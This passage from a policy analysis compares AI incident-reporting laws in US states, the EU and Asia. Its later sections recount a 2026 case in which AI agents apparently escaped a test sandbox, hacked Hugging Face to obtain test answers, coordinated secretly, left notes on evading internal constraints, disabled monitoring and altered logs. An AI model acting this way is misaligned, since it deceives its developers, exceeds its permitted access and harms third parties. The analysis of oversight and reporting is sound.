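Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. But Anthropic supported the amended bill, arguing that without it, competition could push companies to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The business groups thanked Wiener for the amendments but still opposed the bill unless it changed further.

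Requiring actual harm excludes many of the incidents for which an early warning would be most useful. There is a reasonable case for the requirement, because "unauthorized access" to weights could otherwise include an employee who opens the wrong folder, and Cal OES might receive many such reports. But lawmakers could have excluded trivial access while still covering theft, for instance by requiring a report whenever weights leave the company's control.

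New York's bill went through a similar change. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank on data and technology policy. That version's reporting duty was much broader than California's. It covered known or suspected critical harm and also increased risk of such harm, including through unauthorised access to model weights, control failures and autonomous behaviour by a model, according to a summary on JD Supra, a legal publishing site. The theft of weights could therefore have qualified even if it caused no injury. The original text also included a yearly independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*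 (2025). Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* gives its maximum penalties as $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She signed the amendment in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the original article and replaced it with text close to California's. It removed the audit and the ban on deployment, cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of the original figures, and adopted California's definition of an incident, but kept the 72-hour deadline.

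Illinois acted last and restored one of the abandoned duties. Its House passed SB 315 by 110 to 0 in May 2026 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the law as the first in the United States to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly compliance audits by independent third parties. According to the Springfield Business Journal, Pritzker said that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling to do so.

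### The three laws compared

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Reportable incidents | Four categories | Same four | Same four |
| Receiving agency | Cal OES | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
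| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination, or from facts supporting a reasonable belief | 72 hours from facts supporting a reasonable belief |
| Imminent death or serious injury | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
| Content of report | Date, reasons, short description, any link to internal use | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
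| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Public-records law | Reports and summaries exempt | Same | Same |
| Sharing | Incident reports, with state bodies and the federal government | Incident reports and summaries, with other governmental entities | Incident reports, with state bodies and the federal government |
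| Whistleblower protection in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty (large developers only) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| Yearly public-body report | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

The deadlines differ in both length and starting point. Suppose engineers find strong evidence on 1 March that a model has deceived them in a reportable way, and the company finishes its investigation on 11 March. In Illinois the report is due by 4 March, because the clock starts once the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. New York has the same test but adds, as an alternative, 72 hours from "a determination" that an incident has occurred. The act does not say that the earlier date governs, so a developer might argue that it could wait until 14 March. In California the report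 would be due by 16 March if "discovery" means finding the evidence, or 26 March if it means finishing the investigation. A company that operates in all three states will probably follow the shortest deadline and send each state a similar report.

Registration is only a notification, but it could make incident reports easier to use, because an official who reads a one-paragraph report would know whom to call. Under the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), the section of state law on registration, a large developer must name its main owners and three contacts to take questions from the office and other government bodies. The office can charge $1,000 for each day a company fails to register, and large developers share the cost of running the scheme. New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety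 Registration Portal* (2026).

New York's rulemaking power may matter more than its shorter deadline. The state's new office may consider requiring further reports, including information after a critical safety incident. For example, it could require developers to explain the cause fully a month after the first notice, without waiting for the legislature. California and Illinois gave their agencies no comparable power. How New York uses its power will depend partly on whether the office has the staff to write good rules.

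Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor checks whether the developer complies with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so the act does not directly require the auditor to look for incidents that the developer should have reported. The auditor may still find one, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents, and the auditor checks whether the developer followed it. The auditor can see unredacted material, but the state receives a redacted copy of the audit report.

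All three states would let developers comply with a future federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if an agency recognises the federal rule as equivalent. New York's act would still require developers to send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time as they file them. California's act has no such requirement, so Cal OES could no longer learn of incidents if it recognised a federal system. Illinois would recognise only a federal rule that also required independent audits.

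For now, developers send incident reports to each state separately. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggested that states could exchange confidential reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. New York is well placed to try this because its financial regulator receives the reports and the state's act permits, in general terms, sharing with other governmental entities.

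### What a useful internal-use summary would contain

Because so few events count as critical safety incidents, states may learn about models before release mainly through internal-use summaries. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sets out what such disclosures should contain. It focuses on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, generating training data, testing other models and maintaining the systems used for training. These include models that the public can also use, because the danger comes from what a model can access inside the company.

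They group the information under four headings. *Capabilities* covers how an internal model differs from the public ones, its scores on relevant benchmarks, and its share of the company's internal computing. *Usage* covers the model's tasks and how long it works without human direction, whether seconds or days. *Safety mitigations* covers monitoring and other controls, and whether the company has tried to defeat them in tests. *Governance* covers prohibited uses, who has access, and what staff do when a model behaves badly.

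Charnock and colleagues accept that answering everything would be costly, so they pick out four questions as most valuable for the least burden:

- What concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how does it plan to respond to them?
- How do internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models in relevant areas?
- What safety mitigations are in place?
- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

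State law does not require the summary to include any of these answers. A large developer must send "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use", but as Charnock and colleagues point out, SB 53 does not specify what information about internal models this should include. The word "any" also limits the duty to assessments that exist. A separate provision requires the company to describe in its published framework how it assesses and manages internal-use risk, and then to follow that framework. How often and how thoroughly it assesses the risk therefore depends largely on what it has promised. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff, notes that New York requires somewhat more detailed frameworks than California. New York does not, however, require the summaries to contain more.

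Two invented summaries show the difference. In the first, a company tells Cal OES that it assessed internal use during the quarter and judged the catastrophic risk to be low. If that is true, the summary does not clearly violate any part of SB 53. In the second, the company reports that its newest internal model finds serious software flaws far more often than its public model and can change training code. Human experts review 40% of those changes, and staff suspend the model's access if monitors detect an attempt to alter logs. An official would know to ask about the other 60%, and could compare the 40% figure with next quarter's.

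Charnock and colleagues also see value in disclosing recent internal incidents, such as a model's attempt to copy itself out of the company's systems. This would fill part of the gap left by the narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The stolen-password case could appear in a summary even though no state required an incident report about it. However, the three acts don't require a company to include such an event unless it formed part of an assessment and was important enough that omitting it would be misleading.

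Under the proposal, companies would file a new report every 90 days or after any significant change in internal use, whichever comes sooner. The states' three-month default matches the 90-day interval, but under it a company could start using a much more capable model the day after filing and not tell the state for nearly three months. Requiring companies to report significant changes would close that gap, though "significant" would need a clear definition, and companies that change their models constantly might have to file very often.

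Fuller summaries would also make a theft more damaging, a danger the business groups raised when they objected to quarterly filing. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing high-level versions and sharing sensitive details through secure channels. The four priority questions are a sensible compromise because a company can answer them without describing exactly how its defences fail.

It would still be hard to check whether a summary was accurate. All three states prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable ones made in good faith. Charnock and colleagues think companies have little incentive to mislead, since their claims create a written record that regulators can use later. This seems optimistic when nobody outside the company can see the systems described. Their other remedy, outside access, is more persuasive. In 2026 Anthropic, Google,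 Meta and OpenAI each let METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, examine their most capable internal models for a joint risk assessment. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will be able to compare summaries with the underlying records, but they will check whether a company met the law's requirements, which it can do with very little detail.

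## What must developers report in the European Union and in Asia?

The European Union requires developers to send a short notice when they build a very powerful model, and a much fuller report if the model contributes to a serious incident. Its voluntary code of practice calls for more detail than any American state does, and it covers the theft of a model's weights even if nobody is hurt. Experts disagree about whether developers must report incidents involving unreleased models. China and South Korea also require some reports from AI companies, but neither has a reporting requirement designed for accidents with frontier models.

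### The two-week notice

The EU AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", meaning models capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model is in this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold. *Article 52* requires the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

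The notice can be due before training begins. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) tells companies to estimate the total computation before they start the main training run, since they reserve computing power in advance. The notice has to contain little more than that estimate, to two significant figures, and an explanation of how the company reached it. For example, a company that decides on 1 May to train a model with 3 × 10^25 operations would have to notify the Commission by 15 May, even if training started in June. It would not have to report the model to California, because the model would fall below the state's threshold.

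The notice triggers another deadline for companies that have signed the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, though it contains no information about a model's dangers. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories agree to finalize their safety framework within four weeks of the notice and at least two weeks before release. They then have five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Office can therefore ask about a company's precautions while the company can still change them.

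A company can argue in its notice that its model is not among the most capable, and support this with test results or forecasts, but it bears the burden of proof. If a developer has not notified the Commission, the Commission can place the model in the class on its own initiative. The Commission must publish a list of the models in the class, while protecting trade secrets.

The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They warned that the threshold of 10^25 operations might soon cover hundreds of models and urged the Commission to update it. The Commission could read a few hundred two-line notices quickly, but it would also have to review a framework for each model and follow up any incidents.

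### Reporting a serious incident

Article 55 of the Act requires developers of these models to track, document and report "relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures". Reports go to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of four kinds of harm:

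- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" makes this reporting duty broad. If a hospital's software relies on a developer's model and a patient dies after the model miscalculates a dose, the developer may have to report the death even if it never dealt with the hospital. The American state laws would usually not cover such a death.

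Article 55 requires reports "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code supplies the numbers:

| What the model's involvement led to | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

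Companies have longer to report a death than a cyberattack, probably because an attack can spread from one system to the next while officials wait, and because it often takes time to establish whether a model contributed to a death. Latham & Watkins explain that the Act itself sets similar limits of 2, 10 and 15 days for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or hiring. The Code added the five-day category for cybersecurity.

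The reporting period begins when the company becomes aware that its model was involved. A developer that reads about a break-in at another firm therefore has no deadline until it connects the break-in with its own model. The duty to report also applies if the company suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was the cause, but the Code does not make clear whether the period begins with that suspicion or with later confirmation.

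The initial report must cover the dates, the harm and the victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of its involvement, and the company's response. The company notes anything it does not yet know. It must also state what action, if any, it recommends to the authorities. This could help a small agency act quickly, although the company has an interest in the outcome.

Signatories send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The final report must include the root cause, with the inputs and outputs that led to the incident and any safeguards that failed. Signatories must keep their records for at least five years. California does not require such follow-up.

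### Where the definition is uncertain

In the invented case of the stolen password, the developer discovered on 10 January that its model had broken into a software firm. If this was a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report would be due by 15 January. But the Code does not define "serious", and the developer could argue that the breach was not serious because the firm lost no money and the model changed nothing. Latham & Watkins noted when the Code appeared that it left open the criteria for reporting serious incidents, which gives companies some leeway.

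A developer might also argue that the break-in was not a "serious incident". The four harms in the Act do not include cyberattacks, and where the Code uses a term that the Act defines, the Act's definition prevails. An official could answer that reading people's private files breaches their right to data protection, or that stolen weights are valuable property. These arguments are often good, but they are weaker when a model opens a few unimportant files and does nothing else.

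The Code still covers some events that the American laws do not cover. For example, a signatory would have five days to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody. However, the American laws can require a report when a model deceives its developer, even before any harm occurs. Under the Code, such deception would probably count only as a near miss.

Companies do not have to report near misses separately. They must consider near misses when they assess risks, and must review their framework if one suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable. The AI Office would see any resulting changes to the framework. A final report on a serious incident must also mention connected patterns, which may include data on earlier near misses. Officials are therefore likely to learn the details of a near miss only after a serious incident.

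### The template and the effect of signing the Code

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a form for these reports, whose fields follow the Code's list, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Officials can compare incidents more easily if every company answers the same questions. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, by the law firm act legal, notes that the form has no clear field for stating whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This small fault could confuse an official who receives several reports on overlapping incidents.

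Every developer with a systemic-risk model on the EU market must report, whether or not it signs the Code. Signing gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that does not sign must explain why its own methods are adequate, and the Commission assesses the explanation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so signatories get no immunity, and that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

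The Code's deadlines are therefore not law, unlike New York's 72-hour deadline. If a signatory reports a cyberattack after nine days instead of the Code's five, it has broken a commitment, and the Commission could use this as evidence of undue delay. A company outside the Code could argue that nine days was reasonable. The Commission would probably still judge it against the five days its competitors had accepted, but it would have to show that the delay was undue.

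Most of the relevant developers have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused in July 2025, as PPC Land reported at the time. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and has to show in other ways that it meets the AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal matters more for incident reporting, because the chapter xAI signed contains the incident deadlines.

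### Powers since August 2026

For the first year the duties applied, but the Commission could not enforce them. It also treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use the following powers, listed by the law firm Wilson Sonsini:

- request information and documents
- obtain access to a model in order to evaluate it
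- require the developer to correct a fault or reduce a risk
- in serious cases, ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model
- fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher

The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The maximum in California is $1 million per violation. The Commission can also fine a company that ignores a request or answers it inaccurately. If a developer reported the stolen-password case as "brief unauthorised network access, resolved", the AI Office could demand the logs and test the model itself, whereas Cal OES has no express power to do either.

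Developers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act. Businesses may still use these models widely, and until then a developer could leave a serious incident with one of them unreported without breaching the Act.

The AI Office also has ways to learn what a company has left out. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a secure channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises the Office and can formally alert it to a dangerous model.

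The Office intends to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" rather than fines. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls these dialogues its "first tool of choice". In them, the Office assesses how a developer is meeting its duties and helps to clarify what they require. It held such dialogues throughout the first year and expects to continue or intensify them. If a dialogue does not resolve the problem, the Office may use its formal powers.

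Dialogue makes sense partly because nobody yet knows the best way to assess the risks of a frontier model. Engineers may also speak more openly in a discussion than in a legal proceeding, and the approach suits an office with limited staff. But outsiders cannot easily tell what the Office asked for or whether the company did it, and a developer that expects a conversation before any penalty has less reason to hurry. Wilson Sonsini notes that the European Data Protection Board and the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights have both called for strong enforcement of AI rules. Dialogue seems well suited to a disagreement about the quality of a risk assessment, but it is less suitable when a company hides an incident or reports it late, because by then officials have lost the chance to warn anyone.

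### Does the duty cover unreleased models?

Developers do some of their most dangerous tests before release, often with safeguards switched off. The Hugging Face intrusion, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, began in such a test. It is unclear whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report the intrusion to the AI Office.

Küsters, who works on digital policy at the European think tank cep, argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the intrusion probably falls outside the duty. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and Küsters reads Article 55 as applying only to developers whose models are already on the market. The Act's definitions, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 52 Procedure*, support this reading. A "provider" is someone who places a model on the market, and the term "general-purpose AI model" excludes models used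 for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market.

The law firm HSF Kramer took a broader view soon after the disclosure, writing that incidents of this kind could fall under Article 55, depending on their consequences. It did not discuss the exemption. Official texts give this reading some support. The European Commission's *Recital 115*, part of the Act's introductory text, calls for a report if "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". Signatories of the Code promise to report incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which in the Commission's view begins with the main training run. The two-week notice can also be due before training ends, so some of the Act's duties apply before release. But a recital helps to interpret a law and cannot override its articles, and the Code is voluntary.

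Whether the exemption covers an unreleased model probably depends on how that model relates to the company's other models and what the company does with it. Developers often build several versions from one main training run, and the Commission's guidelines treat all of a developer's later work on that run as part of the same model. If an earlier version is already on sale in Europe, an unreleased version therefore counts as part of a model on the market, and the company can hardly rely on the exemption. In the Hugging Face case, HSF Kramer report that OpenAI identified the models involved as GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable pre-release model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market at the time, or the other model came from the same training run as a released one, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption.

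A model from an entirely new training run may still count as "on the market" if the company uses it internally. Under the Commission's FAQ, this applies to models used for internal processes that are essential to providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that writes most of the code for a company's commercial software might qualify, but one that only runs research experiments probably would not.

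Küsters's reading is stronger for new models that a company is still testing. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory. A lawyer might argue that a model which breaks into another company has left the laboratory, but such an escape would not be planned.

Küsters wants the Commission to settle the matter through the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate reporting mechanism. This would help, since most developers would probably follow a clear instruction. But the Commission's guidelines are not legally binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the law authoritatively, and a company facing a large fine would have good reason to ask it to do so.

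California's act covers unreleased models, but most of its incident categories require harm. If the model in the stolen-password case came from a new training run, the developer might not have to report the break-in to California, because nobody was hurt, or to the EU, because the model was not on the market.

European authorities might still hear from the victim. HSF Kramer explain that an organisation must report a breach of personal data within 72 hours, whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent. Under NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors, organisations must give an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. But victims can report only what they know, and when Hugging Face announced the intrusion, it could not say which model had carried it out.

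### China and South Korea

Article 14 of China's 2023 *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* requires a company that discovers illegal content to stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The company must also report users who break the law with its service. The article does not mention models that escape their controls or deceive their developers, and it does not cover near misses. The measures exempt companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so they exclude unreleased models more clearly than the EU's rules do.

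Chinese rules on cybersecurity incidents, in force since November 2025, set much shorter deadlines. Operators of critical infrastructure have as little as one hour to report a major incident, and most other network operators have four. These duties fall on the organisation whose network suffers the incident. If an AI model attacked a Chinese bank, the authorities would expect the bank to report it, and the developer would have to report under these rules only if its own systems were affected.

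South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Article 32 applies to developers of AI systems above a computing threshold, which the government set at 10^26 operations. They must assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. These submissions resemble California's internal-use summaries more than incident reports, because Article 32 sets no deadline for reporting a particular incident and does not mention near misses. The act caps administrative fines at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year.

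Many other countries also have weak arrangements for reporting AI incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries, including China and South Korea, for the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. By the end of August 2026, only six had "relatively stable arrangements" for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. To qualify, a country needed an official channel for AI incidents, a legal duty to report them, and a published official record of at least one specific incident that the authorities had received or handled. It did not have to cover near misses, so the count may overstate how many countries have arrangements for both.

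The assessment covers AI incidents of every kind, and a country could qualify without any rule aimed at frontier developers. It counts EU law for France, Germany and Italy, but excludes general cybersecurity rules that do not mention AI. Employees of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent contributed to the assessment, which is a reason for some caution, although its criteria are published in full.

Records of how these reporting duties are used in practice would show whether they work, but the laws do little to produce such records. Article 14 of the Chinese measures, Article 32 of the Korean act and Article 55 of the EU AI Act do not require the authorities to publish what companies report, and the AI Office must keep the reports it receives under the Code confidential. California's yearly summaries will at least show whether any developer has filed a report.

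## How did governments learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

Governments learned of most AI incidents in 2026 from victims, outside researchers, journalists and companies that disclosed them voluntarily. Authorities have confirmed receiving only one formal incident report, which OpenAI sent to the European Commission about a German website. The Commission would not say when OpenAI sent it. California was the only American state whose frontier reporting law was already in force. A state official told legislators that the law did not cover the best-known incident, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face.

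### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, without the safeguards built into the versions its customers use. The models ran as agents, which work through a task step by step without a person directing them. Some agents left the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. They were apparently looking for the answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report dates the break-in to 11–13 July.

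Hugging Face was the first to notice that it had been attacked. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that the company's own monitoring detected the intrusion and that an autonomous AI agent system carried it out from start to finish. The company had already told law enforcement, but it did not know which model was responsible. The attacker might have used a commercial model with its safeguards defeated, or an open-weight model that never had any. The first officials to hear of the case therefore knew that an AI system had attacked a company, but not whose system it was or whom else it might attack.

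OpenAI took four more days to link the intrusion to its own models. On 17 July it asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alert led OpenAI's security team to unusual activity on the company's research network, which at first seemed unrelated. On 20 July the team found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. The next day OpenAI (2026) publicly named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model as the source of the intrusion.

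OpenAI disclosed its link to the attack on Hugging Face one day after finding it, sooner than any of the American state laws would have required a report. Supporters of voluntary disclosure can fairly cite this as evidence for their position. But Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server, so OpenAI could hardly have counted on staying anonymous. The case therefore provides little evidence of what a company would do if no victim had noticed.

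It is less clear what OpenAI told governments directly. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, asked whether OpenAI had shared information with any government agency, and complained that its 31 August reply did not name any.

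### Earlier signs inside OpenAI

OpenAI's own staff had seen parts of the problem weeks before the break-in.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages through an internal system and reached the internet without permission | One OpenAI team |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert led responders to the agents; on-call staff let the test continue | OpenAI's responders |
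| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage that the agents had caused | OpenAI's security staff |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resumed after repairs | OpenAI |
| 11–13 July | Agents compromised parts of Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion that week |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the intrusion | Law enforcement and the public |
| 20 July | The two companies linked their investigations | OpenAI and Hugging Face |
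| 21 July | OpenAI named its models | The public |
| 26 August | OpenAI published a detailed account of the earlier signs | The public |

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the improvised message board or grasp the significance of the agents' communication. One team had seen the board in May, but the information had not reached the people who needed it. A reporting law can't easily fix this, because a company can only report what someone inside it has recognised. By 27 June, however, responders had traced the suspicious activity to agents in a hacking test. They knew enough to file a short notice if a law had required one, though officials might not have been able to do anything useful with it.

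The public waited 60 days for OpenAI's account of the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* quoted the company as admitting that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". CyberScoop reported that the behaviour had emerged more than two months before the incident.

Journalists had already told officials some of this. Reuters reported on 24 July that an agent had left notes explaining how later agents could free themselves from OpenAI's internal constraints, and that monitoring systems had been disconnected in earlier tests. A group of state attorneys general quoted both claims in a letter ten days later. Casar wrote in September that no OpenAI document had described, confirmed or denied the disconnection. Officials can therefore learn from the press about things a company's own account omits, but they may be unable to verify them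 if they rely on press reports.

OpenAI also asked two independent organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they produced 91 pages, but that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the period 7–13 July. Casar said the period began on 26 June. With either start date, the review left out the first signs in May and the agents' activity on OpenAI's own network after 13 July.

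The August reports still changed the account of the incident considerably. According to Casar's summary, about 1,200 agents had coordinated with each other, some 700 had taken part in the attack, and none had alerted a human. OpenAI's first statement, five weeks earlier, had given no such figures. Officials needed a reliable description of the incident as well as a quick public statement.

### Did state law require a report?

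The break-in injured nobody, and the known losses were far below a billion dollars. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) therefore focuses on the only kind of critical safety incident that does not require harm, deception of the developer, which has three elements.

Arnold and Llerena thought that the agents' conduct might count as **deception to defeat controls or monitoring**, since the agents had got round OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But a model that uses every available means to finish a task is not necessarily deceiving anyone, and in July outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Casar later wrote that investigators had found agents faking records of their actions and trying to alter logs to avoid detection. If so, at least some of the agents' conduct looks very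 much like deceiving a developer to defeat its monitoring.

The break-in began during a test, and KQED wrote that California's law expressly excludes such tests. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute's wording better, because the exclusion is for tests designed to produce the behaviour in question. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a closed environment, and apparently did not intend it to elicit deception or an attack on a real company.

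They considered "materially increased catastrophic risk" the hardest element to satisfy. More skilful hacking raises the possible harm from a model, but so do most improvements in capability, and an intrusion with limited losses is far from mass death or a billion dollars in damage. But the statute's definition of catastrophic risk includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and OpenAI itself publicly called the incident a "warning shot" for the world. It would be awkward for the company to then tell an agency that the event demonstrated no material increase in risk. Still, OpenAI's description is not a legal finding, and a court could reasonably decide either way.

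Arnold and Llerena mainly object that a company must answer these questions before it files a report, although officials need the report to help answer them. If OpenAI discovered the incident on 20 July, its report to California would have been due by 4 August, but the published evidence that agents had tried to hide their actions appeared on 26 August. OpenAI might have known some of it sooner, but it could have decided in good faith on 4 August that it had no duty to report, and later found evidence that it did have one.

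California would also have learned very little from a report, because the law requires only a short description and a few basic facts. OpenAI had published more than that by 4 August. Arnold and Llerena listed questions that officials would need answered, including how secure the test environment was, how long the company took to detect the breach, and whether it had seen similar incidents. OpenAI's August report answered several of these in detail. But according to Casar, neither that report nor the outside review included the agents' instructions or the scoring incentives, which would help show whether OpenAI had inadvertently encouraged the conduct.

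### The California hearing

On 10 August two committees of the California State Assembly questioned officials and company staff about AI and cybersecurity. The committees had planned the hearing before the incidents became public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, testified for Cal OES, the agency that receives incident reports under SB 53.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, asked whether any reports had come in through the portal. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Snow replied that Cal OES was working with OpenAI and Anthropic to share information, and that OpenAI "did not meet the threshold". Snow gave no figure, so the legislators did not learn whether any reports had come in during the seven months since the law took effect. SB 53 keeps the contents of reports confidential, but a total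 would probably have revealed nothing sensitive.

Snow did not say which part of the definition the event had failed to meet. Bauer-Kahan described the threshold in terms of company size, 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The committees' briefing paper, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (California State Assembly, 2026), likewise described reportable incidents as those causing death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage. Neither Bauer-Kahan nor the paper mentioned deception of the developer, the only category that could plausibly have applied. Cal OES may have considered that category privately and rejected it for a good reason, but the legislators were not told of one.

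OpenAI's representative, John Lindsay, told the same hearing that he could not yet give a legal classification of the incident because the investigation was still under way. Cal OES had apparently reached its view before OpenAI finished establishing the facts, and sixteen days before the detailed reports appeared. Snow said, however, that the agency was still evaluating the thresholds and would work with legislators if the thresholds needed to change.

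Cal OES did know about the events themselves. Snow knew that OpenAI had seen similar behaviour from its agents in the weeks before the attack, and named Anthropic and Meta as companies that had also had incidents. Snow acknowledged that this information came from voluntary public disclosures, not disclosures required by law. The agency had since briefed developers on their obligations under SB 53 and was writing procedures for how the state would respond to such incidents and which agencies should take part.

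Bauer-Kahan thought the companies' voluntary disclosures, including the detailed report that OpenAI had promised, were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53. That was a fair comparison of their contents, since OpenAI's report ran to 37 pages and a developer can satisfy the law with a paragraph. The weakness of the voluntary arrangement is that OpenAI chose what to publish, what the outside reviewers could examine and when the public would read the results. A longer report to the state could also have given officials, in confidence, details that a company would reasonably leave out of a public document.

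State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still considered it a strong law but did not think the work was finished. In September, Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that Wiener thought Governor Newsom should have accepted the broader original draft.

### Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Kyla Guru, who works on cyber threats at the company, told the California hearing that staff had reviewed about 141,000 logs of hacking tests and found three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic announced the cases on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's statement.

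These cases differed from OpenAI's. Guru explained that an outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open because of a miscommunication with Anthropic. The models had been told in their instructions that they had no internet access, and the real organisations had names very similar to those in the exercise. According to Guru, the models had not broken out of anything and believed they were still in the test.

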